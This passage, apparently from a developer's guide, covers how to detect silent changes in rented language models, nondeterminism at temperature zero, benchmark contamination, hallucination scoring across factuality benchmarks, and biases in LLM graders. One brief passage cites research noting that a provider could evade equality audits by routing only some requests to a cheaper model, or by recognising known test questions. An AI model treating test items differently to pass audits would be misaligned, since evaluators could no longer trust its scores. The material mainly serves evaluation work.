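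Neither method shows whether the answers got better or worse, or whether the provider changed the model, the software or the hardware. But a developer can use an alarm to decide when to rerun a more expensive test of answer quality. That test should use the same regression set, prompts and settings each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that none of the drift studies it reviews states the resolution of its measurement. A developer should work out the smallest drop that the regression set could detect before treating a steady score as proof that nothing changed.

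The simplest protection is to request a pinned version, a dated name that the provider promises not to point to a different model. The 2025 monitoring gives some support for this, since it found no change on any of 19 OpenAI endpoints, including a dated version of GPT-4o. However, the system that serves a pinned model may still change.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic

In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described how answers from its Claude models had got worse without any new version. The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so the fault affected some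 users much more than others.

The second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third was an error in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chips. This error sometimes made the system discard the most probable token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

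Anthropic's tests before deployment missed all three. The company says this happened because its evaluations were too noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and committed to running them continuously on the live service.

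An application developer would have had even less chance of noticing. With 0.8% of requests affected, a test of 500 questions would include about four of them. In the single hour when the share was 16%, the test would include 80, but if the fault spoiled one in five of those answers, the score would fall by only 3.2 points.

A second case, in spring 2026, involved hidden settings and instructions. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium on 4 March. A second change dropped some of the model's earlier reasoning. On 16 April, Anthropic also added an instruction to write less. This made the code worse, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later. The company's evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users had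 reported.

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), these changes affected Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Agent SDK (a toolkit for building products), but not the API, which connects developers directly to the model. A developer who uses the API and sets the reasoning effort explicitly therefore depends on fewer hidden parts than one who builds on the provider's finished tools.

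### Model Equality Testing

Several companies may serve the same open-weight model, and some alter it to save money, often by quantisation, which stores the parameters with fewer digits. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to check whether a company's endpoint still behaves like the original model.

The tester gives the same prompts to a reference copy P and to the endpoint Q, and collects several answers from each. Two answers to the same prompt count as similar if they have the same token, or the same character, in many of the same positions. With s for the average similarity of pairs of answers, the distance between the two models is:

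MMD = s(P, P) + s(Q, Q) − 2 × s(P, Q)

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose two answers from the reference match in 40% of positions on average, and two from the endpoint match in 42%, but one from the reference and one from the endpoint match in only 30%. The distance is 0.40 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.30, or 0.22. If the reference and the endpoint were the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to 0.

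Chance alone can produce a small distance, so the tester mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and computes the distance again, perhaps 1,000 times. If five of the random splits give 0.22 or more, the probability that identical models would produce a distance that large is about 0.005. This is a two-sample test, and it requires no reference answers or judgments about quality.

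With about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected quantisation and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as a model's output) 77.4% of the time in the median case. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints differed from the versions Meta had released. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one was as far from the original as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Microsoft's Azure and Together AI passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

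A different model isn't always worse. On programming tasks, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. The test can also miss alterations. Cai and colleagues found that it detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. They also point out that a dishonest provider could make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model.

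Only the company that trains a closed model such as GPT or Claude has a reference copy of it. A developer can still save a sample of the model's answers and compare later answers with them. This can reveal a change, but not whether the endpoint was serving the advertised model when the sample was saved.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Developers often try to make tests repeatable by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the software chooses tokens, to 0. The same question often still produces different answers, even though the software always takes the most probable token at this setting.

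In 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the main cause to the number of other people using the service. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which chips add numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The differences inside a model are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

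Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 had "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 had "New York City". After engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this method took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Developers who rent a model can't make this change because they don't run the server.

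A developer can run the test several times to see how much the results vary. Chen and colleagues did this with opinion questions. GPT-3.5 answered 27% of them differently in June than in March, but when they ran each version twice, the two runs differed on only 2.8% of questions in March and 7.0% in June. Most of the 27% was therefore a real change. If five runs of the shop's test score between 88% and 91%, a single score of 89% after an update is not evidence of improvement or decline.

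### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that test questions, often with their answers, are in a model's training data. The model may then repeat memorised answers, in which case its score is a poor measure of how well it handles new questions.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured this effect by training small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with solutions. Up to ten copies made little difference to the share of problems solved. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped to near the maximum. But when the problems had different wording or numbers, the contaminated models solved practically none, just like the models that had never seen the test.

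The number of copies needed would be different for a large commercial model. The effect on scores also varies. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) added three copies of six tests to the later training of a model with 7 billion parameters, and its average score rose from 42.5% to 53.3%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that the effect grows with repetition but can fade as training continues. Meta's own check in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimated that 52% of one test, Natural Questions, was contaminated, with almost no effect on the score. The overlap between a test and the training data therefore doesn't show how inflated a score is, and outsiders usually can't measure that overlap.

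The remedy is to write private questions. They also protect against a provider that recognises well-known test questions and treats them differently, a trick that Cai and colleagues discuss. However, the provider receives the private questions whenever the developer runs the test, so the developer should replace some of them from time to time and check whether the contract allows the provider to train on them.

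The shop's returns page is public, so a model may have seen it in training. To check whether the chatbot uses the page it is given, a developer can also change the return period to "17 days" on a test copy and ask about it. If the chatbot answers "14 days", it did not take the answer from that copy.

### When a provider retires a version

Pinning works only while the provider keeps the version available. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that OpenAI maintained its dated versions for only a few months, after which developers had to update. Some providers instead redirect requests to another model. One of the eight changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected in 2026 matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. From 29 January, Together AI sent requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

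Before the old version disappears, the developer can run the regression set on both versions and save the old answers. Comparing the answers one by one shows more than comparing average accuracy. On questions from a US medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4% between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The new version corrected some mistakes and made others, and an average can't show whether the new mistakes concern something as important as a dose or a deadline.

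Prompts may need revising too when a model is updated. Chen and colleagues also tested a program that searched Wikipedia to answer questions and required the model to reply in a set format. They kept the program and its prompts the same across model versions. With GPT-4, exact matches rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, largely because the March version had often got the format wrong. With GPT-3.5, exact matches fell by almost 9 points.

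### A grader that changes

Many developers also rent the model that grades the answers. If the score of the shop's chatbot falls from 90% to 84%, the chatbot may have got worse or the grader may have become stricter. A change in format can also break grading software that searches for an exact string such as "[yes]". When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets, it followed the instruction 99.5% of the time in March but only 0.5% in June, because the June version capitalised the first letter.

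To tell whether a change in scores comes from the answers or the grader, the developer can save a set of human-labelled answers and have the grader rescore them regularly. Because the saved answers stay the same, a shift in their scores beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the grader. The developer can also use a second grader from another provider, since the two are unlikely to change on the same day. If only one grader's scores drop, the developer should check that grader first. Even if the graders agree, both may be wrong. An open-weight grader on the developer's own computers avoids unannounced updates, but it may be less accurate than the best rented model.

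### What the developer still controls

Since the developer still controls the prompts, the documents and usually the search, it helps to record these with every test answer, along with the date, the model name, the settings and the passages that the search found. The developer can then rerun one part of the system at a time:

| What the developer reruns | What stays fixed | What a lower score suggests |
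|---|---|---|
| Grading of saved answers | Answers and grading instructions | The grader has changed |
| Answering from saved passages | Questions, prompt and passages | If the grader is steady, the model or its serving has changed |
| The whole system | Questions and prompt | If the other two scores are steady, the documents or the search have changed |

Suppose the chatbot starts giving the wrong return period. If it still answers correctly from the saved passages, the shop should look for an outdated page or a fault in the search. If it now answers incorrectly from those passages, the shop can switch to another version or provider, or change the prompt and rerun the test.

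The developer can also measure the whole system's answers to the fixed questions and to samples of live traffic. Neither test requires access to the provider's training data or parameters. A published benchmark score for the model can't replace these tests, because it doesn't cover the shop's prompts, documents or search.

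## Tests of accuracy and grounding before release, 2024 to 2026

Published benchmark scores can still help a developer decide which models to try. Tests of factual accuracy differ most in how they score abstentions, where the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. The scoring rule can change which model ranks highest.

### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a set of short questions that each have one accepted answer. A grader reads the question, the reference answer and the model's response, then labels the response correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the reference is "30 days", the response "You have 30 days" is correct and "14 days" is incorrect. "I don't know, please check the terms of sale" is not attempted. "I'm not sure, but I think 14 days" is still incorrect.

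Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 30. A second model has the same knowledge but guesses on those 30 and gets 6 right by chance.

| Measure | How to compute it | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct / all questions | 60% | 66% |
| Attempted accuracy | Correct / (correct + incorrect) | 86% | 66% |
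| F1 | Harmonic mean of the two rows above | 71% | 66% |
| Hallucination rate, version 1 | Incorrect / all questions | 10% | 34% |
| Hallucination rate, version 2 | Incorrect / questions not answered correctly | 25% | 100% |

By accuracy the guessing model is better, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers.

Both versions of the hallucination rate are in use, so a company could report 10% for the first model and a critic 25%, from the same answers. The second version can rise when a model improves. If the first model learned the answers to 20 of the questions on which it abstains, it would still make 10 mistakes, but only 20 questions would lack a correct answer, so the second rate would double to 50%.

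These measures also depend on correct references. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, a catalogue of the company's tests, SimpleQA contained noisy and incorrect labels, favoured some topics and repeated questions. The company's researchers addressed these faults in SimpleQA Verified, which has 1,000 questions. Such faults matter more as models get better. If 3% of the references are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%, and any higher score means that the model matched some of the errors.

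### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that scoring by accuracy helps explain why models make things up. Wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. A company that tunes its models to do well on such tests ends up with models that guess. In their view, a few separate hallucination tests can't offset this as long as the main benchmarks score by accuracy.

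They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if p is greater than t, so the model does best by answering when its confidence is above t and abstaining otherwise. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The cautious model in the example then scores 60 − 3 × 10, or 30, and the guessing model scores 66 − 3 × 34, or −36.

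The developer has to choose the threshold t according to how much harm a wrong answer does. For a shop that can pass a question to an employee, giving the wrong return period may well be worse than abstaining. A threshold of 0.9 would make each wrong answer cancel the points earned by nine right ones.

The other measures in the table also set thresholds, but implicitly. Attempted accuracy is at the opposite extreme from accuracy, because a model could get 100% by answering only the question it is most likely to get right. F1 lies between them. It equals 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions), so one more guess raises it on average if the chance of being right exceeds half the current F1, which is about 35% for the cautious model.

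Real models differ as much as the invented ones. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for FACTS Parametric, a Google test of 2,104 short questions that models answer without web search. The wrong answers column below shows the remainder after subtracting correct answers and abstentions, so it includes any responses the grader could not classify.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Attempted accuracy | F1 |
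|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 41.1% | 58.2% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31.0% | 64.3% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% | 49.6% | 24.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.7% | 14.4% | 69.9% | 18.4% | 16.9% |

OpenAI's o3 gave 1.3 more correct answers per 100 questions than GPT-5, but also about 10 more wrong ones. The two smaller models, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, had nearly the same accuracy, but Grok 4 Fast was wrong more than four times as often.

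### The FACTS suite

FACTS Parametric is one of four tests that Google DeepMind launched together in December 2025:

| Part | Task | Public questions | Private questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | Answer a short factual question from memory | 1,052 | 1,052 |
| Search | Answer a question with the help of a web search tool | 890 | 994 |
| Multimodal | Answer a question about an image | 711 | 811 |
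| Grounding v2 | Write a long answer from a supplied document | 860 | 859 |

According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), the data science platform Kaggle keeps half the questions private to guard against contamination, runs the tests and publishes the results. The FACTS Score is the average accuracy over the suite's four parts.

The search questions require several steps. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three boxers, identified only by their nationalities and Olympic appearances. Every model uses the same search engine, so the test compares how well the models search.

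For the image questions, people wrote lists of essential and non-essential facts. An answer counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing on the list, in the image or in common knowledge. One model's description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's black signature was white.

These are some of the results from launch, in per cent:

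| Model | FACTS Score | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.4 | 50.0 | 41.8 | 43.2 | 62.4 |

The average score is of little use to someone building a chatbot that answers from a set of documents. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average but scored 5 points lower on grounding than its predecessor, which is more than the margin of error of about 2 points on each score. GPT-5.1 scored lower than the older GPT-5 on all four parts. o3 scored about the same as GPT-5 on factual knowledge but barely half as high on grounding.

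Abstention also affects the search scores. When Claude Opus 4.5 attempted a search question, it was right 88.2% of the time, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro at 87.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 trails by more than 10 points in the table because it abstained on 16.9% of the questions, while Gemini 3 Pro abstained on 4.4%.

Google designed the suite, and Gemini models grade the answers to the parametric and search questions, so there is some reason to doubt Gemini's lead. Cheng and colleagues compared the parametric grades with those of a mixed panel that included o3 and Grok 4, and the ranking stayed the same. The choice of search questions put Gemini at a disadvantage. Google removed the ones that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and the people who wrote the hardest group had to check that Gemini 1.5 failed on them.

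The leaders have since changed. In March 2026, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest listed GPT-5.2 first on grounding, with 76.17%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on search, with 85.56%, and on parametric questions, with 78.93%. The top score on each part had risen only about 2 points since launch, far less than the 20 points between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on search.

### How FACTS Grounding v2 scores an answer

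The grounding part is the closest of the four to a RAG system. It works as follows:

1. The model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a user's request and an instruction to use only the document. The documents cover medicine, law, technology, finance and retail.
2. The model writes a long answer, such as a summary or an explanation.
3. Two graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, separately decide whether the document or the request supports every claim that needs support. A single unsupported claim fails the whole answer.
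4. The same two graders decide whether the answer sufficiently addresses the request. If not, the answer is "ineligible" and counts as inaccurate, even if every word of it is grounded.
5. Each grader's score is the share of answers that pass both checks, and the final score is the average of the two.

The eligibility check rules out answers that stay grounded by saying very little, so the final score combines groundedness with relevance. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is grounded but ineligible because it names no specific reason.

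The all-or-nothing rule in step 3 makes scores look low. If an answer contains 20 claims and each has a 98% chance of being supported, the whole answer passes only about 67% of the time. A model with a score near 70% may therefore make claims that are nearly all supported.

The graders, which make many mistakes themselves, also affect how high the scores are. *FACTS Grounding* (2024), Google DeepMind's announcement of the test's first version, reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%. A year later the best score on the same prompts was 74.2%. Google had replaced the three original graders and slightly changed the grading instructions, so the lower score doesn't show that models had got worse. Developers can reliably compare grounding scores only within one version of the test.

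### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions drawn from academic and industry sources on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0. This scoring is the same as the rule of Kalai and colleagues with t set to 0.5. The total is scaled to run from −100 to 100 and is positive if a model gives more right answers than wrong ones.

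When the test appeared in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Claude Opus 4.1 came first, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Claude led because it abstained more often when it did not know the answer, while the other two relied more on answering a larger share of questions correctly.

The questions, as well as the scoring rule, must help explain why Claude Opus 4.1 did so well on AA-Omniscience. On FACTS Parametric, it answered 33.2% of the questions correctly and abstained on 29.9%, which leaves 36.9% wrong. Under the AA-Omniscience rule, it would score about −4 there and GPT-5 about 25. The FACTS Parametric questions cover facts in Wikipedia, many of them about artists or sport, whereas those in AA-Omniscience cover professional subjects. Even within AA-Omniscience, different models led in law, business and health,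 so Artificial Analysis recommends choosing a model by subject instead of taking the overall leader.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its AA-Omniscience benchmark. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the new total as 3,000 questions, which each model answers once, without tools such as web search. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions changed, but the best results are now far above zero. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%.

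The difference between these two figures, 79 and 67, implies that Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis uses the second version of the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct. Twelve wrong answers out of 21 such responses give a rate of about 57%. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a small model, at 8%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, so a low hallucination rate is informative only next to the accuracy. A buyer who sees "57%" without an explanation could easily take it for the share of all answers that are wrong.

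Artificial Analysis publishes 10% of the original questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. Memorising the public questions would have raised scores on them, so contamination appears to have had little effect on this test.

### HalluHard and the effect of web search

A model that searches the web can still cite documents that don't support what it writes. HalluHard measures this in conversations that open with one of 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines or programming. Each conversation continues with two follow-up questions, and the model has to cite a source for its factual claims. A grader then searches the web, opens the cited source, even if it is a PDF, and checks whether it supports the claim.

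For programming questions, the grader instead checks the whole response for invented packages, imports or functions, and marks it as failed if it contains any. The figures below are hallucination rates in per cent, so lower is better. The average covers individual claims in the first three subjects and whole responses in the last.

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Coding | Average |
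|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved the average for Claude Opus 4.5, the best result of any model tested in HalluHard. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases and Claude did slightly worse on coding.

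Search eliminated most references that were wrong or didn't exist. On research questions, these fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Claims that the cited source did not support fell by a smaller proportion, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. This was partly because many research papers are PDFs, which the models could find but not open, so they could cite the right paper and still misstate its contents.

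Mistakes also carried over from one turn to the next. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later ones. In the three subjects that required citations, later answers contained more hallucinations than earlier ones. In coding, later answers contained fewer, probably because users' requests got narrower as the conversation went on. Tests with single questions, such as SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, can't detect either effect.

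In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models abstained more often when asked about artworks or papers that did not exist than about obscure real ones. The developers suggest that training data often contains traces of obscure subjects, which makes models more likely to guess. For the shop's chatbot, a question about a real product with missing details may therefore be a harder test of abstention than one about an invented product.

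The tested models date from 2025, and the newer models on the AA-Omniscience list may well do better. Finding a source and reporting it correctly are still worth testing separately on any model.

### Humanity's First Exam

A model that scores 97% could be failing the same 3% of questions every time or failing any question 3% of the time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases in *Humanity’s First Exam* by asking the same easy questions repeatedly and in several variants.

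Google researchers published the test in November 2026. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each made up of a starting prompt and three close variants. Most people can do the tasks, which include counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture and following a formatting rule. The researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five recent models had failed it at least once in four attempts and the failure would surprise people.

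The results depend on these measures:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| pass@1 | The share of single attempts that are correct |
| pass@4 | The share of prompts on which at least one of four attempts is correct |
| pass⁴ | The share of prompts on which all four attempts are correct |
| Family pass@4 | The lenient rule applied to families: a failed attempt does no harm if a retry succeeds |
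| Family pass⁴ | The share of families in which all four attempts at all four prompts are correct, 16 answers in total |

The Family Reliability Gap is family pass@4 minus family pass⁴. It is large if a model can do a task but doesn't do it every time.

Among the 18 models in the study, the top five had a pass@1 between 96% and 98% and a family pass@4 of 100%. Their family pass⁴ was between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. They could solve every family with retries but failed at least once in about one family out of seven. Across all 18 models, the gap between family pass@4 and family pass⁴ ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable model to 80.1 for the least reliable.

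The top models' failures clustered in certain families. If a model had an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt, it would get all 16 answers right in only about 61% of families, but the actual average is much higher. This clustering is useful to developers because they can find such weak spots by testing, whereas purely random failures could turn up anywhere.

The figures don't apply directly to text chatbots, because about 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception and the researchers had deliberately looked for prompts that cause models to make mistakes. A shop can still use the method by putting the question about the return period to its chatbot in four wordings, four times each, and counting how often all 16 answers are right. If customers ask that question hundreds of times a day, this figure matters more than one correct answer in a test.

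### What public tests leave out

Public tests can't measure how well a shop's chatbot finds the right page in the shop's own documents. FACTS Grounding gives the model the document, while AA-Omniscience and FACTS Parametric give it none. FACTS Search requires the model to search, but on the open web, with a search engine Google chose. Public tests also can't show whether the shop's documents are up to date.

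The mix of questions also differs from real use, partly on purpose. For FACTS Parametric, Google kept only questions that five open-weight models had all answered wrongly, and Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. This makes the best models easier to rank, but the scores don't estimate how often an ordinary customer would get a wrong answer. A model that gets 30% of these questions wrong may get 3% of a shop's daily questions wrong, or 30% if the shop's customers ask about poorly documented topics.

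### Building a private test set

A developer can answer these questions only with a test set drawn from the product's own subject. Three entries for the shop might look like this:

| Question | Accepted response | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How many days do customers have to return headphones? | 30 | Current terms of sale, with the date of the last check |
| I got my headphones three weeks ago. Can I still send them back? | Yes | The same |
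| How long does the headphones' battery last? | The chatbot says that it doesn't have this information | None of the shop's documents states it |

The second question tests whether the chatbot can apply the rule. It also shows whether the chatbot relied on the outdated page, since a 14-day limit would lead to "no". The third tests whether the chatbot declines to answer when a detail about a real product is missing. HalluHard suggests that models are prone to guess in such cases.

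Real customer questions are the best starting point. If the chatbot is not yet in use, they can come from emails to the service desk, for instance. Common questions should appear about as often as customers ask them, so that the average score reflects normal use. Hard or risky questions belong in a separate set with its own score, because adding a few more of them to the main set would lower the average even if the chatbot had not changed.

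The rules for FACTS Parametric are a good guide to wording test questions. Each question asks for a single fact, specifies the kind of answer expected and has only one correct answer. That answer is a short name or number, because a model could guess a yes or no. The answer to the shop's second question is yes, so it needs to be paired with a question whose answer is no, such as the same question about headphones that arrived six weeks ago. Google also required that answers stay the same over time. For prices and deadlines, a shop can instead store the source with each answer and review the affected questions whenever the source changes.

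Someone other than the author should check each entry. For FACTS Search, three people independently checked whether each answer was correct, whether it was the only correct answer, and whether it was likely to change within five years. Google kept only the questions that passed every check by all three. A small team may not have three people to spare, but a second reader who looks for another valid answer will catch many of the same problems.

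The number of questions limits how small a difference the test can show. For an accuracy a on n independent questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) / n)

At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 8 points with 100 questions and 4 points with 400. Four wordings of one question don't count as four questions in this calculation, because a chatbot that lacks the fact will probably get all of them wrong.

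It helps to divide the questions into two parts, as the public benchmarks do. The developer uses one part while adjusting prompts and search settings, and runs the other only before a release. Otherwise the adjustments gradually fit the particular questions, and the score rises without benefiting customers.

For each run, the developer should record the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, not just one percentage. These three counts are enough to calculate all the measures above, including a score with any error penalty that suits the product. The developer should also check the abstentions, because declining to give the battery life is right, but declining to give the return period means that the search or the prompt has failed.

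## How often the graders are wrong and how to correct for it

Graders produce most of the counts behind the scores in the previous section, and they make mistakes. A developer can estimate how often by having people label some of the same answers, and can then correct the score. If the grader is weak, though, the corrected score may be less certain than a score based only on a small sample labeled by people.

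### MT-Bench

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of a grader with people. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Six models answered them, and then GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, looked at pairs of answers and chose the better one or called a tie.

With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a person on 85% of the first questions, while two people agreed with each other on 81%. Guessing would give 50% agreement. With ties as a third possible verdict, the figures were 66% and 63%, and guessing would give 33%.

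The 85% figure slightly overstates GPT-4's reliability. GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders, and the calculation left out pairs where the two verdicts conflicted, which counted as ties. Agreement also ranged from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality. A developer comparing two versions of one chatbot should expect agreement closer to 70%.

MT-Bench measures which answer people prefer, not whether the answer is correct. In a small test on ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments. It made this mistake even on an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it. The failures fell to 6 when GPT-4 had to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when the instructions included a solution it had written beforehand.

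### Order, length and self-preference

Zheng and colleagues also named three biases that researchers have tested for since. To test for order bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then had graders compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in only 24%. The test was hard because the two answers were often nearly alike. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

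This bias has almost disappeared in some of the newest graders. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured how many more verdicts changed when two answers swapped places than when the same prompt was sent again. The difference was at most 6 in 100 verdicts for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 21 and 37 for two older models.

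Other graders still have order bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four graders picked the better of two summaries. Swapping the order reversed the result in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and in 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Lukassen and colleagues also found order bias in all eight models of a new type that returns a probability for each verdict instead of writing text. Developers have a reason to switch to this type, because a typical language model from 2026 costs 37 times as much per judgment, but they should then ask in both orders and average the probabilities.

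Most groundedness graders see one answer at a time, so the order of answers can't affect them, but length can. For MT-Bench, the researchers took 23 answers containing a list and put a reworded copy of the list in front of it. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 did in 2. The five newer models that Lukassen and colleagues tested tended to mark padding down instead, so a correct but wordy answer can lose to a worse one. An emotional tone or an invented citation in the better answer still changed their verdicts.

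*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve graders, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human judgments of 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. On average, the graders chose the longer answer in 64.9% of cases and people did so in 60.2%. For judgments of overall quality, the gap reached 9 percentage points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Longer answers also tend to contain more, so not all of this is due to length itself.

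The third bias, self-preference, is the hardest to establish. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude-v1's won 25% more often when Claude-v1 was the judge. But both models also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so the researchers drew no conclusion. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites later work showing that, in a simple comparison, a judge's preference for better answers can look like favouritism.

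Mikhailov and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each grader's marks with those that people and unrelated graders gave the same answers. In 9 of 12 combinations, the grader favoured answers from its own family of models by 5 to 11 points, with the largest gap when GPT-5 graded GPT-4's answers. A shared family did not always mean higher marks, since GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but marked GPT-4's down by 7.

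Using several graders is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because they make the same mistakes. The five best graders in *PRIMEAPE* agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.46) than with people (0.28). On 8.9% of the judgments, all five gave the same verdict, which differed from the human label. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best grader alone.

Reading the grader's explanation doesn't help much either, because the explanation for a wrong verdict usually argues clearly for it. When a verdict was wrong, people who saw only the explanation could tell which verdict it supported 87% of the time.

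### The FACTS graders on 320 answers

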